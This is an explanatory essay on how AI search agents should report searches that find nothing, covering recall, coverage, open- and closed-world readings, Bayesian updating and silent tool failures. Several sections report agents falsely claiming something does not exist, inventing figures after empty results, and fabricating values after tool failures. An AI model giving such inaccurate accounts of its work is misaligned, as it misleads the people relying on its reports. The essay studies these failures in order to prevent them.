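# How AI agents should report the scope and limits of a search that found nothing

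## What an agent claims when it reports that it found nothing

A search agent is an AI system, built around a large language model, that answers questions by calling search tools, reading what they return and searching again. People use search agents to find out whether something exists, such as an earlier study of the same question, a known flaw in a piece of software, or a customer's order in a database. A search has an empty result when it finds nothing relevant, whether the tools returned no records or several hundred irrelevant ones. The agent must describe that result to someone who did not watch the search. "I found no earlier study" is true after a careless search as well as a thorough one, so a reader who has to act on it needs to know where the agent looked, how it looked, and how likely it was to find a study if one existed.

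### Search agents and the vocabulary of search

Early systems that combined language models with search retrieved documents once for the user's question and wrote one answer from them. They could not refine a query after seeing poor results, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) points out. *ITER* (2026) credits three tool-using systems, WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT, with turning search into an action the model can repeat while it works on a problem. "Deep research" agents build on this pattern.

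Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents through a simple version of the loop. At each step, the model wrote its reasoning and then either called one of two tools or gave its final answer. One tool returned short extracts from the five documents that best matched a query, and the other fetched a document's full text. The results were added to the history, which the model read before its next step. A run could also end without an answer if the agent reached 128 turns or 150 minutes, or if the history outgrew the amount of text the model can take in. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33 across the agents. An agent's trace is the full record of its tool calls and their results.

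A search tool rarely reads through the documents when it receives a request. It consults an index built in advance, which in its simplest form lists the documents that contain each term. The documents covered by the index are the collection. *An example information retrieval problem*, from a Stanford textbook, shows how combining the index entries for Brutus, Caesar and Calpurnia finds the Shakespeare plays that mention Brutus and Caesar but not Calpurnia, including *Hamlet*. A query is what the user or agent sends to the tool, and the textbook distinguishes it from the information need behind it. Someone interested in pipeline leaks also wants documents that use the term "pipeline rupture", but a literal search for "pipeline leaks" will not return them. Many current tools, including the one Liu, Zhu and colleagues used, compare meanings instead of exact words, so they miss fewer such documents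 but still miss some.

Two measures describe how well a search did. Let $A$ be the set of relevant documents and $B$ the set that the search retrieved. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* defines

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieved. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports a test on dental implants in which human reviewers found 23 relevant articles among 124. ChatGPT's deep research function selected 13 articles, 11 of them relevant, so its precision was 85% (11 of 13) and its recall was 47.8% (11 of 23). The paper also reports an accuracy of 88.7% and suggests that the tool could help to test whether a research topic is new. Accuracy is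 a poor guide for that purpose because 99 of the agent's 110 correct decisions were to leave out irrelevant articles. A novelty test depends on whether the agent would find earlier work, and here it missed more than half of the relevant articles.

*Evaluation*, following Swets, also interprets recall as the probability that a search retrieves an item, given that the item is relevant. In this form, recall applies to a search for a single item. The recall formula doesn't help when a search finds nothing, because it gives zero if relevant items exist and zero divided by zero if none do, and the agent can't tell which is the case. The agent has to estimate recall from something other than its own results.

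The textbook formula for recall counts only documents in the collection, but a question about whether something exists usually covers more than that. The question scope is everything the question covers, while the search scope is everything the search could have returned, given its sources, dates, filters and access. Coverage is the share of the question scope that lies inside the search scope. If the databases hold 80% of the relevant items and the queries find 90% of those, recall for the whole question is 72%.

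### Three claims in one sentence

In an invented example, someone asks an agent whether any randomised trial (a study that assigns patients to treatments by chance) has tested a generic drug for a rare condition. The agent runs 14 queries over three databases and the web, screens 420 records and finds no such trial. When it reports that it "found nothing", it could be making any of three claims.

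The most modest claim is that these 14 queries returned no such trial. It describes what happened in the search, so anyone with the trace can confirm it. It remains true even if the agent misspelled the drug's name in every query.

The agent makes a larger claim if it says that the collections contain no such trial. It then needs reason to think that its queries would have matched such a trial and that it would have noticed the match among the 420 records. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which describes a system for checking what other agents did, requires the scope of such a claim to match the source checked. Before the system reports that an agent never called a certain tool, it checks every recorded tool call. An exploratory search with no matches, or a truncated view, establishes nothing about content the system did not examine.

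Even a complete search of a collection cannot establish that the trial does not exist. An experiment in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "AI scientist" pipelines, programs that generate research ideas and sometimes carry them out. Most of these include a novelty check, which searches earlier papers for anything too close to the new idea. The researchers reworded published papers as new proposals and gave each check a pool of papers to search, once with the original in the pool and once without it. Removing the original changes the correct verdict from "not novel" to "novel", even though the paper still exists, because the verdict covers only the papers in the pool.

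A search can also be limited to what exists when it is run. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes a check on whether two old drafts had ever been released. Neither appeared in a listing of 454 published posts, so neither was online at that time. But one draft describes its own accidental release, so the listing could not rule out that someone had read it earlier.

Agents can go from the smallest of these claims to the largest without any sign that they have done so. Wesley Shoffner describes a test of this in *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*. He placed an API, an address where other programs can request a service, at an unusual path on his company's website and sent eight agents to find and use it. None found it, and five reported that the site had no such API, although it was working one path segment away from where they had looked. Eight runs on one website do not establish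 how common this error is.

The engineering post *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026) gives a linguistic reason why an agent that found nothing may report that nothing exists. It argues that a model that has to describe an empty list in a sentence tends to write a negation, because that is the most natural English for an empty list. The explanation is plausible, but the post offers no experiment to support it. In the benchmark paper *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) include telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist" among the abilities an agent needs to know when to stop.

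### Why a negative is harder to check

If an agent reports a duplicate passage at line 240 of a file, the reader can open the file and check, but a report of no duplicates gives no location to check. The agent can also word that report the same way, and with the same confidence, whether its search was sound or broken.

Shoffner's experiment had a strict version of this imbalance. His API signed each successful response with a cryptographic code that no agent could forge, so he could confirm all 53 successes without trusting the agents' accounts. The failures had no signature for him to check. He knew that the five reports of a missing API were false only because he had put the API there himself. The person asking about the drug trial doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find, and can check the agent's answer only by repeating the search or reading a record of it.

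### Four reasons for an empty result

An agent can come back with nothing for four reasons, and each calls for a different piece of work.

| Reason | In the drug example | Step that deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The thing does not exist | Nobody has run the trial | Weighing how far the empty result should lower belief in the trial |
| It lies outside the sources | Only a journal that none of the sources cover reported the trial | Recording the sources, dates and filters, and comparing them with the question |
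| It is in the sources but the queries missed it | The record uses an older name for the drug | Estimating recall |
| The tool failed | A database timed out, and the agent took the blank response for an answer | Testing the search with a known item that it ought to return |

An agent can have trouble noticing gaps in the sources it searches. *No Results Is Not Absence* describes a support agent that tells a customer there is no record of an order, because the order takes ninety seconds to reach the copy of the database that the agent checks. Access rules have a similar effect, because a database may return only the rows the agent has permission to read, without any sign that others exist. An agent may also assume that an incomplete source is complete. When Shoffner's site published a machine-readable list of its services that left out the API, 11 of 16 agents still found it, against 7 of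 8 when the site published nothing and the API was at a guessable path. He concludes that an incomplete list is worse than none, because agents believe it and stop looking. The groups are so small that the difference could be chance, but the explanation deserves a larger test.

The evidence on missed queries is firmer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave all six agents the same search tool and the same collection of about 100,000 documents. For each of 830 questions, they had human judgements of which documents in the collection contained the answer. On average, the weakest agent retrieved 52.0% of those documents and the strongest retrieved 78.7%. Since the collection and tool were the same for every agent, the difference of almost 27 points must come from the queries. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a document containing the answer, those agents answered correctly 73.8% of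 the time, compared with 2.2% for the agents that retrieved none.

In the same experiment, one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, sent 11.3% of its search calls in a format that the surrounding program rejected, so those searches never reached the index. It also ended 38.0% of its runs without a final answer, mostly because it ran out of room for text. When it ran out of room, it output "No answer found," which a reader could easily mistake for a finding. Rejected calls leave an error in the trace, but silent failures, in which the call goes wrong and the response looks normal, do not. In one incident, a silent failure led an agent to tell its user that a real event had never happened.

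Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that software label each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale before the model writes about it. If an agent cannot reach a facility's database, the result is a lookup error, and the agent may not report that the facility has zero capacity. An empty match means that the lookup worked but found nothing. Song leaves open whether this counts as a real negative, because that depends on what the source covers. The labels therefore show when a tool failed, but after an empty match they don't show whether nobody ran a trial or the agent's queries missed one.

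### What the reader needs the agent to disclose

The person in the drug example could judge the answer if the agent disclosed the sources it searched, the methods it used, and its estimated recall.

If the agent doesn't name its sources, the reader cannot tell whether the three databases include registries, where researchers record trials before publishing them, or whether they cover the decades when doctors first used the drug. A funder might then pay for a trial that someone has already run, or a doctor might tell a patient that nobody has studied the treatment when the only study is in a journal the agent didn't search.

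Leaving out the methods hides a different set of mistakes. "Fourteen queries" could mean fourteen approaches to the question or one approach worded fourteen ways, and a specialist who saw the list might quickly notice that the condition had another name until recently. The filters matter as much. So does the screening, because an agent that judged 420 records by their titles alone could have discarded the trial after retrieving it. Without these details, nobody can repeat the search next year to find out whether the answer has changed.

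Estimated recall is the disclosure that readers are most likely to guess for themselves, by assuming that a long search was thorough. The results of Liu, Zhu and colleagues don't support that assumption. The agent with the highest recall made a median of 14 searches per question, and the agent with the lowest made 33. Runs that ended in wrong answers were longer than runs that ended in right ones, at least partly because an agent that has not found the evidence keeps looking for it. So the 14 queries and 420 records in the drug example could come from a search that would almost certainly have found the trial, or from one that would have missed it half the time.

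In some systems, nobody reads the report. Liu, Zhao and colleagues audited novelty checks that decide which ideas receive computing time and human attention. The seven existing checks in their audit gave only a pass or a fail, with reasons. When a check passes an idea because it found no close earlier work, the pipeline moves on to the next stage and carries forward any error in that search.

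## What an empty result can and cannot support

An agent that finds nothing can answer "no" only if it has reason to believe its sources hold every record the question asks about and its queries would have found a match. Otherwise, the empty result lowers the probability that the thing exists, by an amount that depends on the search's recall. Database researchers worked out the rules for the complete case. The arithmetic for the incomplete case is the same as in searches for lost ships and aircraft.

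### Open and closed readings of a database

If a company's payroll has no entry for Ana Ruiz, the company does not employ her. But she may be a jazz musician even if a volunteer-run list of jazz musicians omits her. The conclusion about the payroll relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from a database as false. The open-world assumption treats the truth of a missing statement as unknown. Raymond Reiter defined both in the 1970s, and *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes his definitions. An open reading allows only answers that follow from the contents of the database, while under a closed reading "certain answers are admitted as a result of failure to find a proof".

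Each reading has a drawback. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small database entry on Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed reading gives "no" and the open reading gives "unknown". The "no" is correct, but the entry also omits her French citizenship, so the closed reading would wrongly give "no" to a question about that. The open reading avoids this mistake only because it never allows a "no" based on a missing entry. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes an odd result of this rule. A database with 500 Bob Dylan songs has to return "maybe" when someone asks whether he wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu, unless it names another composer.

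An agent that draws on many sources should not treat every missing record as a "no", or every one as unknown, because a source can be complete for one kind of record and patchy for another. A hospital database might hold every prescription the hospital issued but only the allergies that patients mentioned. Under a local closed-world assumption, a missing record counts as "no" only for the kinds of record that someone has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a software service whose record shows that it passed its tests but contains nothing about approval to deploy it. The same record means that the service has no approval if the approval records are complete, but leaves the question open if they are not.

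No source can be complete for a question if it is unclear what counts as an answer. Razniewski and colleagues call a database complete for a query when it returns exactly what an ideal database, holding every true statement, would return. They add that for some subjects no such ideal exists. Playing the violin was one of Einstein's hobbies, but nobody could list them all, because it is unclear whether going for walks counts. The question about the drug trial is definite enough, because a study either randomly assigned patients with the condition to the drug or it did not. "Has anyone had a similar idea?", which is roughly the question behind a novelty check, is much less definite. Someone has to decide what counts as similar before an agent can answer it with a firm "no".

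### The coverage rule

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn these ideas into a rule for reading evidence that does not mention the thing in question. The absence justifies "no" only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the question scope. If $S(E)$ is the scope of the evidence and $S(q)$ is the question scope, the evidence must be complete over $S(E)$, and

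$$S(q) \subseteq S(E).$$

If either condition fails, the answer is "unknown".

In one example, someone asks whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The evidence is a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because the conference may have published papers that the search did not return. The answer is also "unknown" if the list is the complete official index of the main track, because a paper in another track would not appear in it. The titles are the same in all three cases, so an agent that looks only at them cannot tell which answer is right.

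An agent that finds no such title in the main-track index can firmly say that no main-track paper had one, as long as it makes clear that the wider question is still open.

A search agent also rarely sees a whole index, only what its queries returned. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in auditing, where someone has to decide whether the records of an automated action are complete. It distinguishes between a record being absent from the retrieved set and being absent from everything the auditor can inspect. In the drug example, the first corresponds to the claim that the queries returned no trial, and the second to the claim that the collections contain none. To make the second kind of claim, the auditor has to know which interfaces collected the records, how long the system keeps them and what the index covers.

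Even a complete inspection applies only to the moment when it took place. Wu and Zhang construct a case in which an action creates a duty to deliver a final report by time 30. An auditor who inspects everything at time 31 and finds no report can correctly record a gap. The report arrives at time 40, which closes the gap without making the earlier finding wrong. Finding no report also does not prove that one never arrived, since a system that keeps records for a limited period may have deleted it. An agent that searches a live database likewise needs to allow for later additions and earlier deletions.

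### How well language models apply the rule

Min and colleagues tested the rule with a benchmark called CROWN-QA. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of short texts on subjects such as academic records, drug contraindications and conference proceedings. Both texts in a pair come with the same question and list the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". In one text, the evidence covers the question completely, so the right answer is "no". In the other, the evidence is partial or is complete only for a different scope, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that always answers "no", or always answers "unknown", gets half of the texts right but never both texts in a pair.

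The texts express coverage in four ways. Some state it outright ("this is the complete list"), and others paraphrase it ("the official registry of all" items of some kind). A third group leaves the model to infer coverage from the type of source, so that a "master index" is complete and a "highlights digest" is not. The last group is adversarial and prominently mentions a complete source without establishing that the evidence shown covers the question.

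Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence settles it. The table gives both rates for three models under seven sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Qwen3.5-9B: over / under (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5: over / under (%) | Gemma-4-12B: over / under (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
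| Coverage rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate, with step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

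Without the rule, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Gemma answered "no" to about three quarters of the questions that the evidence left open. Combining the rule with step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku, and from 23% to 71% for Gemma. Other instructions mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. When Qwen rechecked its answers, its over-closure rate fell to 8.8%, but it answered "unknown" to 42.3% of the questions that the evidence had settled.

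For the certificate, the model had to fill in three fields: the scope of the question, what the evidence covers, and whether the evidence covers the whole question. Qwen and Haiku did better with the certificate than with the plain rule, but Gemma did worse. About half of the wrong certificates from Qwen and Haiku, and 72% of those from Gemma, first went wrong in the field for what the evidence covers. This suggests that software that has a record of what a source covers could prevent many of these errors by filling in that field itself.

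The models did worst when they had to infer coverage from the type of source. Given the rule and allowed to reason, Haiku got both answers right in 100% of the pairs that explicitly contrasted complete with partial evidence, but in only 15.1% of those where the only clue was a phrase such as "highlights digest". It usually recognised the complete source but treated the partial one as complete too. The coverage rule also requires "unknown" when coverage is ambiguous, so the correct answer would be the same even if a phrase like "activity feed", another of the partial sources, could be read either way.

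The result was similar with real documents. Min and colleagues gave the models incomplete lists of titles from the conference proceedings they were asked about. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 66.5% of the time, Haiku 27.8% and Gemma 3.4%. On drug-label excerpts explicitly marked as incomplete, the three models scored between 85% and 100%. The comparison is loose because the documents also differ in other ways, but it gives developers a good reason to make search tools clearly label partial results.

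In the tests by Belardinelli and colleagues, most models erred in the opposite direction. The prompts formally declared which kinds of record were complete, so the models didn't have to infer this. Under the local closed-world assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "unknown" in every case where the relevant record type was incomplete. Where the record type was complete and the right answer was "no", it was correct only 62% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.5 only 57%. When the task was to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, both models asked for more information in over a fifth of the cases where they should have denied the request. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no errors, so current models can do this task.

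The two benchmarks used different models, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret. Models may hesitate to answer "no" when a list is formally declared complete, but answer "no" too readily when a list merely looks official. Agents mostly work with the second kind of list. The three models in CROWN-QA are also small or inexpensive, so its error rates are not reliable estimates for the strongest agents of late 2026.

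### How far an empty result lowers the probability

In the drug example, the agent searched three databases and the web, and nobody can guarantee that these hold every trial. The coverage rule therefore gives "unknown", which is correct but doesn't help the reader much. A careless search and an excellent one would both get that answer, but we can use probability to distinguish them.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the trial exists. Let $r$ be the recall, here the chance that the search finds the trial if it exists. The search can come back empty in two ways. Either the trial exists and the search missed it, which has probability $p(1-r)$, or the trial does not exist, which has probability $1-p$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trial exists after all:

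$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a trial exists is 0.3, so that 300 of 1,000 such questions have a trial to find. A search with a recall of 0.85 misses 45 of those trials and also returns nothing for the 700 questions without one. A trial therefore exists in 45 of the 745 cases where the search finds nothing, or about 6%. With a recall of 0.5, a trial exists in 150 of 850 such cases, or about 18%. With a recall of 0.99, it exists in 3 of 703, or about 0.4%. So when an agent reports "I found no such trial", the chance that the trial exists could be about 18% or about 0.4%, depending on the search's recall.

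The $r$ in this formula includes coverage. With the 72% recall worked out earlier, from 80% coverage and queries that find 90% of what is covered, the remaining probability is 11%. An agent that used only the 90% figure would get 4%. Better queries can't make up for missing sources. Even if the queries found every trial in the databases, $r$ would be 0.8 and the remaining probability would be 8%. The probability falls to zero only when $r$ is 1, which requires complete sources and queries that find everything in them, so the coverage rule's firm "no" is a special case of the formula.

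### The search for Air France Flight 447

Search theory, the study of how to look for lost or hidden objects, treats a failed search as information about where the object is. It grew out of work by Bernard Koopman and others for the US Navy in the 1940s. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes applying it to an airliner that disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. French investigators had established that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Several searches had failed by July 2010, when the investigators asked for a new analysis.

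The analysts represented the possible locations of the wreck by 75,000 points, each with a probability $w_n$. For each failed search, they estimated the probability $d_n$ that it would have detected the wreck at that point, and then updated the weights:

$$\tilde{w}_n = \frac{(1-d_n)\,w_n}{\sum_m (1-d_m)\,w_m}.$$

This is the same calculation as for the drug trial, with $d_n$ in place of $r$, except that the aircraft had to be somewhere. Any probability that left one patch of ocean therefore moved to the others, whereas with the drug trial some of it moves to the possibility that there is nothing to find.

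One of the failed searches had listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues gave the sensors a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and capped all their estimates at that level because manufacturers' and operators' figures had proved optimistic in the past. They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was 0.92 if they survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which produced a combined estimate of 0.77. With that chance of detection, a patch of ocean with a 30% chance of containing the wreck would drop to 9% after the ships heard nothing there.

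The wreck lay in water that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, it produced no signal. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash. If so, the ships had no chance of hearing them, and the silence was not evidence about the wreck's position. The analysts had suspected this and prepared a second map that ignored the listening search. Search teams found the wreck in one of that map's high-probability areas in April 2011, after one week of new searching.

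The analysts' estimate of $r$ was wrong. They had some evidence that the sonar searches worked, because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, but they had no comparable evidence that the beacons were transmitting. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the wreck's location and the state of the beacons together. Hearing no signal would then have raised the probability that the beacons were dead as well as lowering the probability that the wreck was nearby. Similarly, an empty result makes it more likely that an agent's search was broken.

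### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

If $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and $r$ is above zero, $p(1-r)/(1-pr)$ is smaller than $p$, so an empty result from any search that could have found the thing lowers the probability that it exists. This conflicts with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", taken literally. A blog post on Econlib quotes a short proof by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The probability before a search is a weighted average of the probabilities after success and after failure, so if success would raise it, failure has to lower it.

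Defenders of the slogan usually have in mind studies that were too weak to find anything. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, discuss a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by a clinically worthwhile amount, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

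Putting $r = 0.05$ into the formula lowers a prior of 30% to 29%. Even this overstates what the trial showed. The formula assumes that a search never finds something that isn't there, whereas a test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If $f$ is the false alarm rate, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

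When $r$ and $f$ are equal, the result is exactly $p$. The trial was about equally likely to report a difference whether or not there was one, so its negative result provided practically no information and the slogan is correct here.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, states that not finding a sign of something is evidence that it is absent only if the sign was more likely to turn up with the thing present than with it absent. In his example, someone who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and sees none has some evidence that no bear came by. Someone who never looked has no such evidence, and neither does someone whose friend covers up every track. For a search agent, a tool call that failed silently amounts to not looking, and a database that hides rows the agent lacks permission to read is like the friend who covers the tracks.

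For searches that fall between these cases and a thorough search, the dispute is about how strong the evidence from an empty result is. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true, and that a charitable reading is that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence. This fits the formula when $r$ is small, since a recall of 0.1 lowers a prior of 30% only to 28%. Calling the evidence weak would be misleading for a search with a recall of 0.99. The slogan is also true if "evidence" is taken to mean proof, because no search with a recall below 1 can prove that something does not exist.

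Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* raises a different objection, based on the study of the Earth's distant past. Brewer describes the usual probabilistic view as treating absence as evidence when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they still argue from absence. Brewer's explanation is that these arguments are useful because they lead researchers to investigate the surrounding assumptions. The formula doesn't need a strong expectation, since even a small $r$ has some effect. But Brewer's point is good advice for an agent with a weak search. The agent may learn more by asking why it found nothing, for instance whether the drug once had another name, than by calculating that 30% has become 28%.

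### Who should supply the prior

The obvious objection to using the formula is that $p$ is subjective. A specialist who has followed the condition for twenty years and a student who first read about it this morning will start from different probabilities, and the agent has no authority to choose between them. It doesn't need to. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-r),$$

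so the agent can report $r$ and let readers apply it to their own starting point. The table gives the remaining probability that the trial exists, for three priors.

| Probability before the search | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.85 | Recall 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 18% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 82% | 57% | 8% |

A reader who was 90% sure that the trial exists should still think it more likely than not after an empty search with a recall of 0.85. An agent that reported only "6% likely to exist" would have built its own prior into the figure, and the reader could not remove that prior.

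Estimating recall also takes judgement, as when Stone and colleagues weighted the two beacon scenarios. But recall describes the search, which the agent ran and the reader did not see. The agent can also test it, for example by checking whether the search finds items the agent already knows exist.

The reader's reason for believing in the trial can also affect how easy it would be to find. Suppose the specialist remembers hearing about it at a regional congress in the 1980s. That memory raises $p$ but lowers $r$, because databases are less likely to include a trial presented only there. A single recall figure for all trials would then overstate the strength of the empty result for this reader. The agent can reduce the problem by estimating recall separately for the kinds of record its sources cover well and the kinds they cover badly.

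## Checking that the search worked

Before an agent reports an empty result, it needs to check that its search worked. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes how the agent mentioned earlier came to deny that a real event had happened. Someone had asked the agent to verify the event, and it searched a chat workspace. One query had a display name with spaces in a field that expected an ID, and the API returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query produced so much output that it overflowed into a file, which the agent never opened.

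The agent had run a control query to confirm that the tool worked, but the query left out the faulty filter, so it could not reveal the fault. A positive control, which is a search for a known item that the tool should return, tests only the parts of the search that it uses.

### Filters that fail without an error

The malformed chat filter caused a silent failure. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) also uses the term for incomplete responses if nothing warns the agent or user. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes such failures likely. It begins with four searches of one commercial database of people, all of which returned HTTP status 200, the web's code for success.

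| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

The database's term for vice presidents is "vp", so the search for "vice_president" matched nobody. The third search had a hyphen in its size filter where the vendor expects a comma. It returned exactly as many records as the search with no size filter, which suggests that the server ignored the malformed filter. An agent that makes this mistake can also conclude that there are no matches, if it reads the first page of 160,884 mostly irrelevant people and finds nobody suitable.

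Software could catch both mistakes if it had the rules. An API usually comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters (the fields a caller can fill in). If the schema lists the accepted values, a program can reject anything else before the search runs. Schemas often omit such rules, though. Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of accepted values, and 15.2% had any rule that a program could check. Many of the others, such as a person's name, may not need one. But 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose but not in the schema.

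To find out what happens when a caller breaks a rule, the researchers made three calls for each parameter. Call A gave the parameter a valid value, call B gave it an altered value that a language model might write, such as a synonym or a plural, and call C left it out. They compared the number of results and which five came first.

| Result of call B | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The server or an intermediary rejects it | Explicit error |
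| Same as A | The server understood the altered value |
| Empty, although A returned records | Silent failure: a false zero |
| Same as C | Silent failure: the server ignored the filter |
| Anything else | Silent failure: the server read the value as something different |

One study scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Excluding calls the server understood, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an explicit error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently.

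The calls went through Monid, a company that gives customers access to many vendors' services through one connection. The contrast is less surprising than it looks because Monid's own software raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The experiment therefore shows that a program enforces machine-readable rules, but gives little evidence of how the vendors would have handled those calls. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and they tested only cheap, read-only services available through it. The 44 silent failures did happen on the vendors' servers, but 44 in 61 is not an estimate of the failure rate for APIs in general.

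### What models did with false zeros

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding information security staff at US companies. The description of the department field gave one example, "executive", but the database accepted at least 17 other terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the database did not accept. They failed in 9 of 178 attempts with two other fields whose descriptions stated the accepted values.

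In a further experiment, the models received the database's response and could search again before answering. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero records. The model tried a different value in 11 of these (12%), without success. Models searching for security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database lists these people under "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the answer stated that there were no such people, usually without a hedge. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In another 12%, the answer included an invented figure.

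A model could have spotted this fault from the question alone. Let $b$ be the probability, before the search, that it is broken and will return nothing whatever the database holds. Let $e$ be the probability that a working search would come back empty. Then

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)e}.$$

An agent most needs to test its search tools when an empty result is plausible. Suppose $b$ is 0.2. A working search for engineers at US companies would almost never come back empty, so even with a generous $e$ of 0.001, an empty result raises the probability that the search is broken above 99%. In the drug example, with a prior of 30% and a recall of 0.85, a working search comes back empty 74.5% of the time. An empty result then raises the probability of a fault only from 20% to 25%, which gives the agent little reason to suspect one. Yet allowing for a fault doubles the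 probability that the trial exists, from 6% to 12%.

Adding one line to the schema to list the terms the department field accepts reduced failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Only a tool's maintainers can make this change, so an agent using someone else's database still has to run its own checks.

Explicit errors also help models to report honestly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and made every tool call fail. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user under the main set of instructions. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers either asserted a value that the tool's response did not support or gave a false reason for withholding it. The rate was 8.1% when the tool reported success but returned no data. Gemini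 2.5 Flash is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so the contrast matters more than the rates. An error flag can't cover every case because, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, a search tool can't detect that it missed something.

### Databases that agents can only partly search

Singh and colleagues tested 15 biological and medical databases through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific tools. A language model compared each database's website, API and documentation and proposed possible silent failures. An agent then ran test queries, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand, confirming 91 failures in 198 test cases. This is not a failure rate for scientific tools, because the researchers tested faults that the documentation had already hinted at. Of the faults, 52 were in the databases' APIs and 25 were in the wrappers, the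 code that connects an API to the agent. A person using the website would often have seen information or search options that the agent could not reach.

Some of these gaps could produce an empty result. EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search through the wrapper returns at most 1,000. A disease search on the website of CIViC, a database of cancer variants, can include the disease's subtypes, but the same search through the API may leave them out. An agent using the API could therefore miss evidence filed under a subtype.

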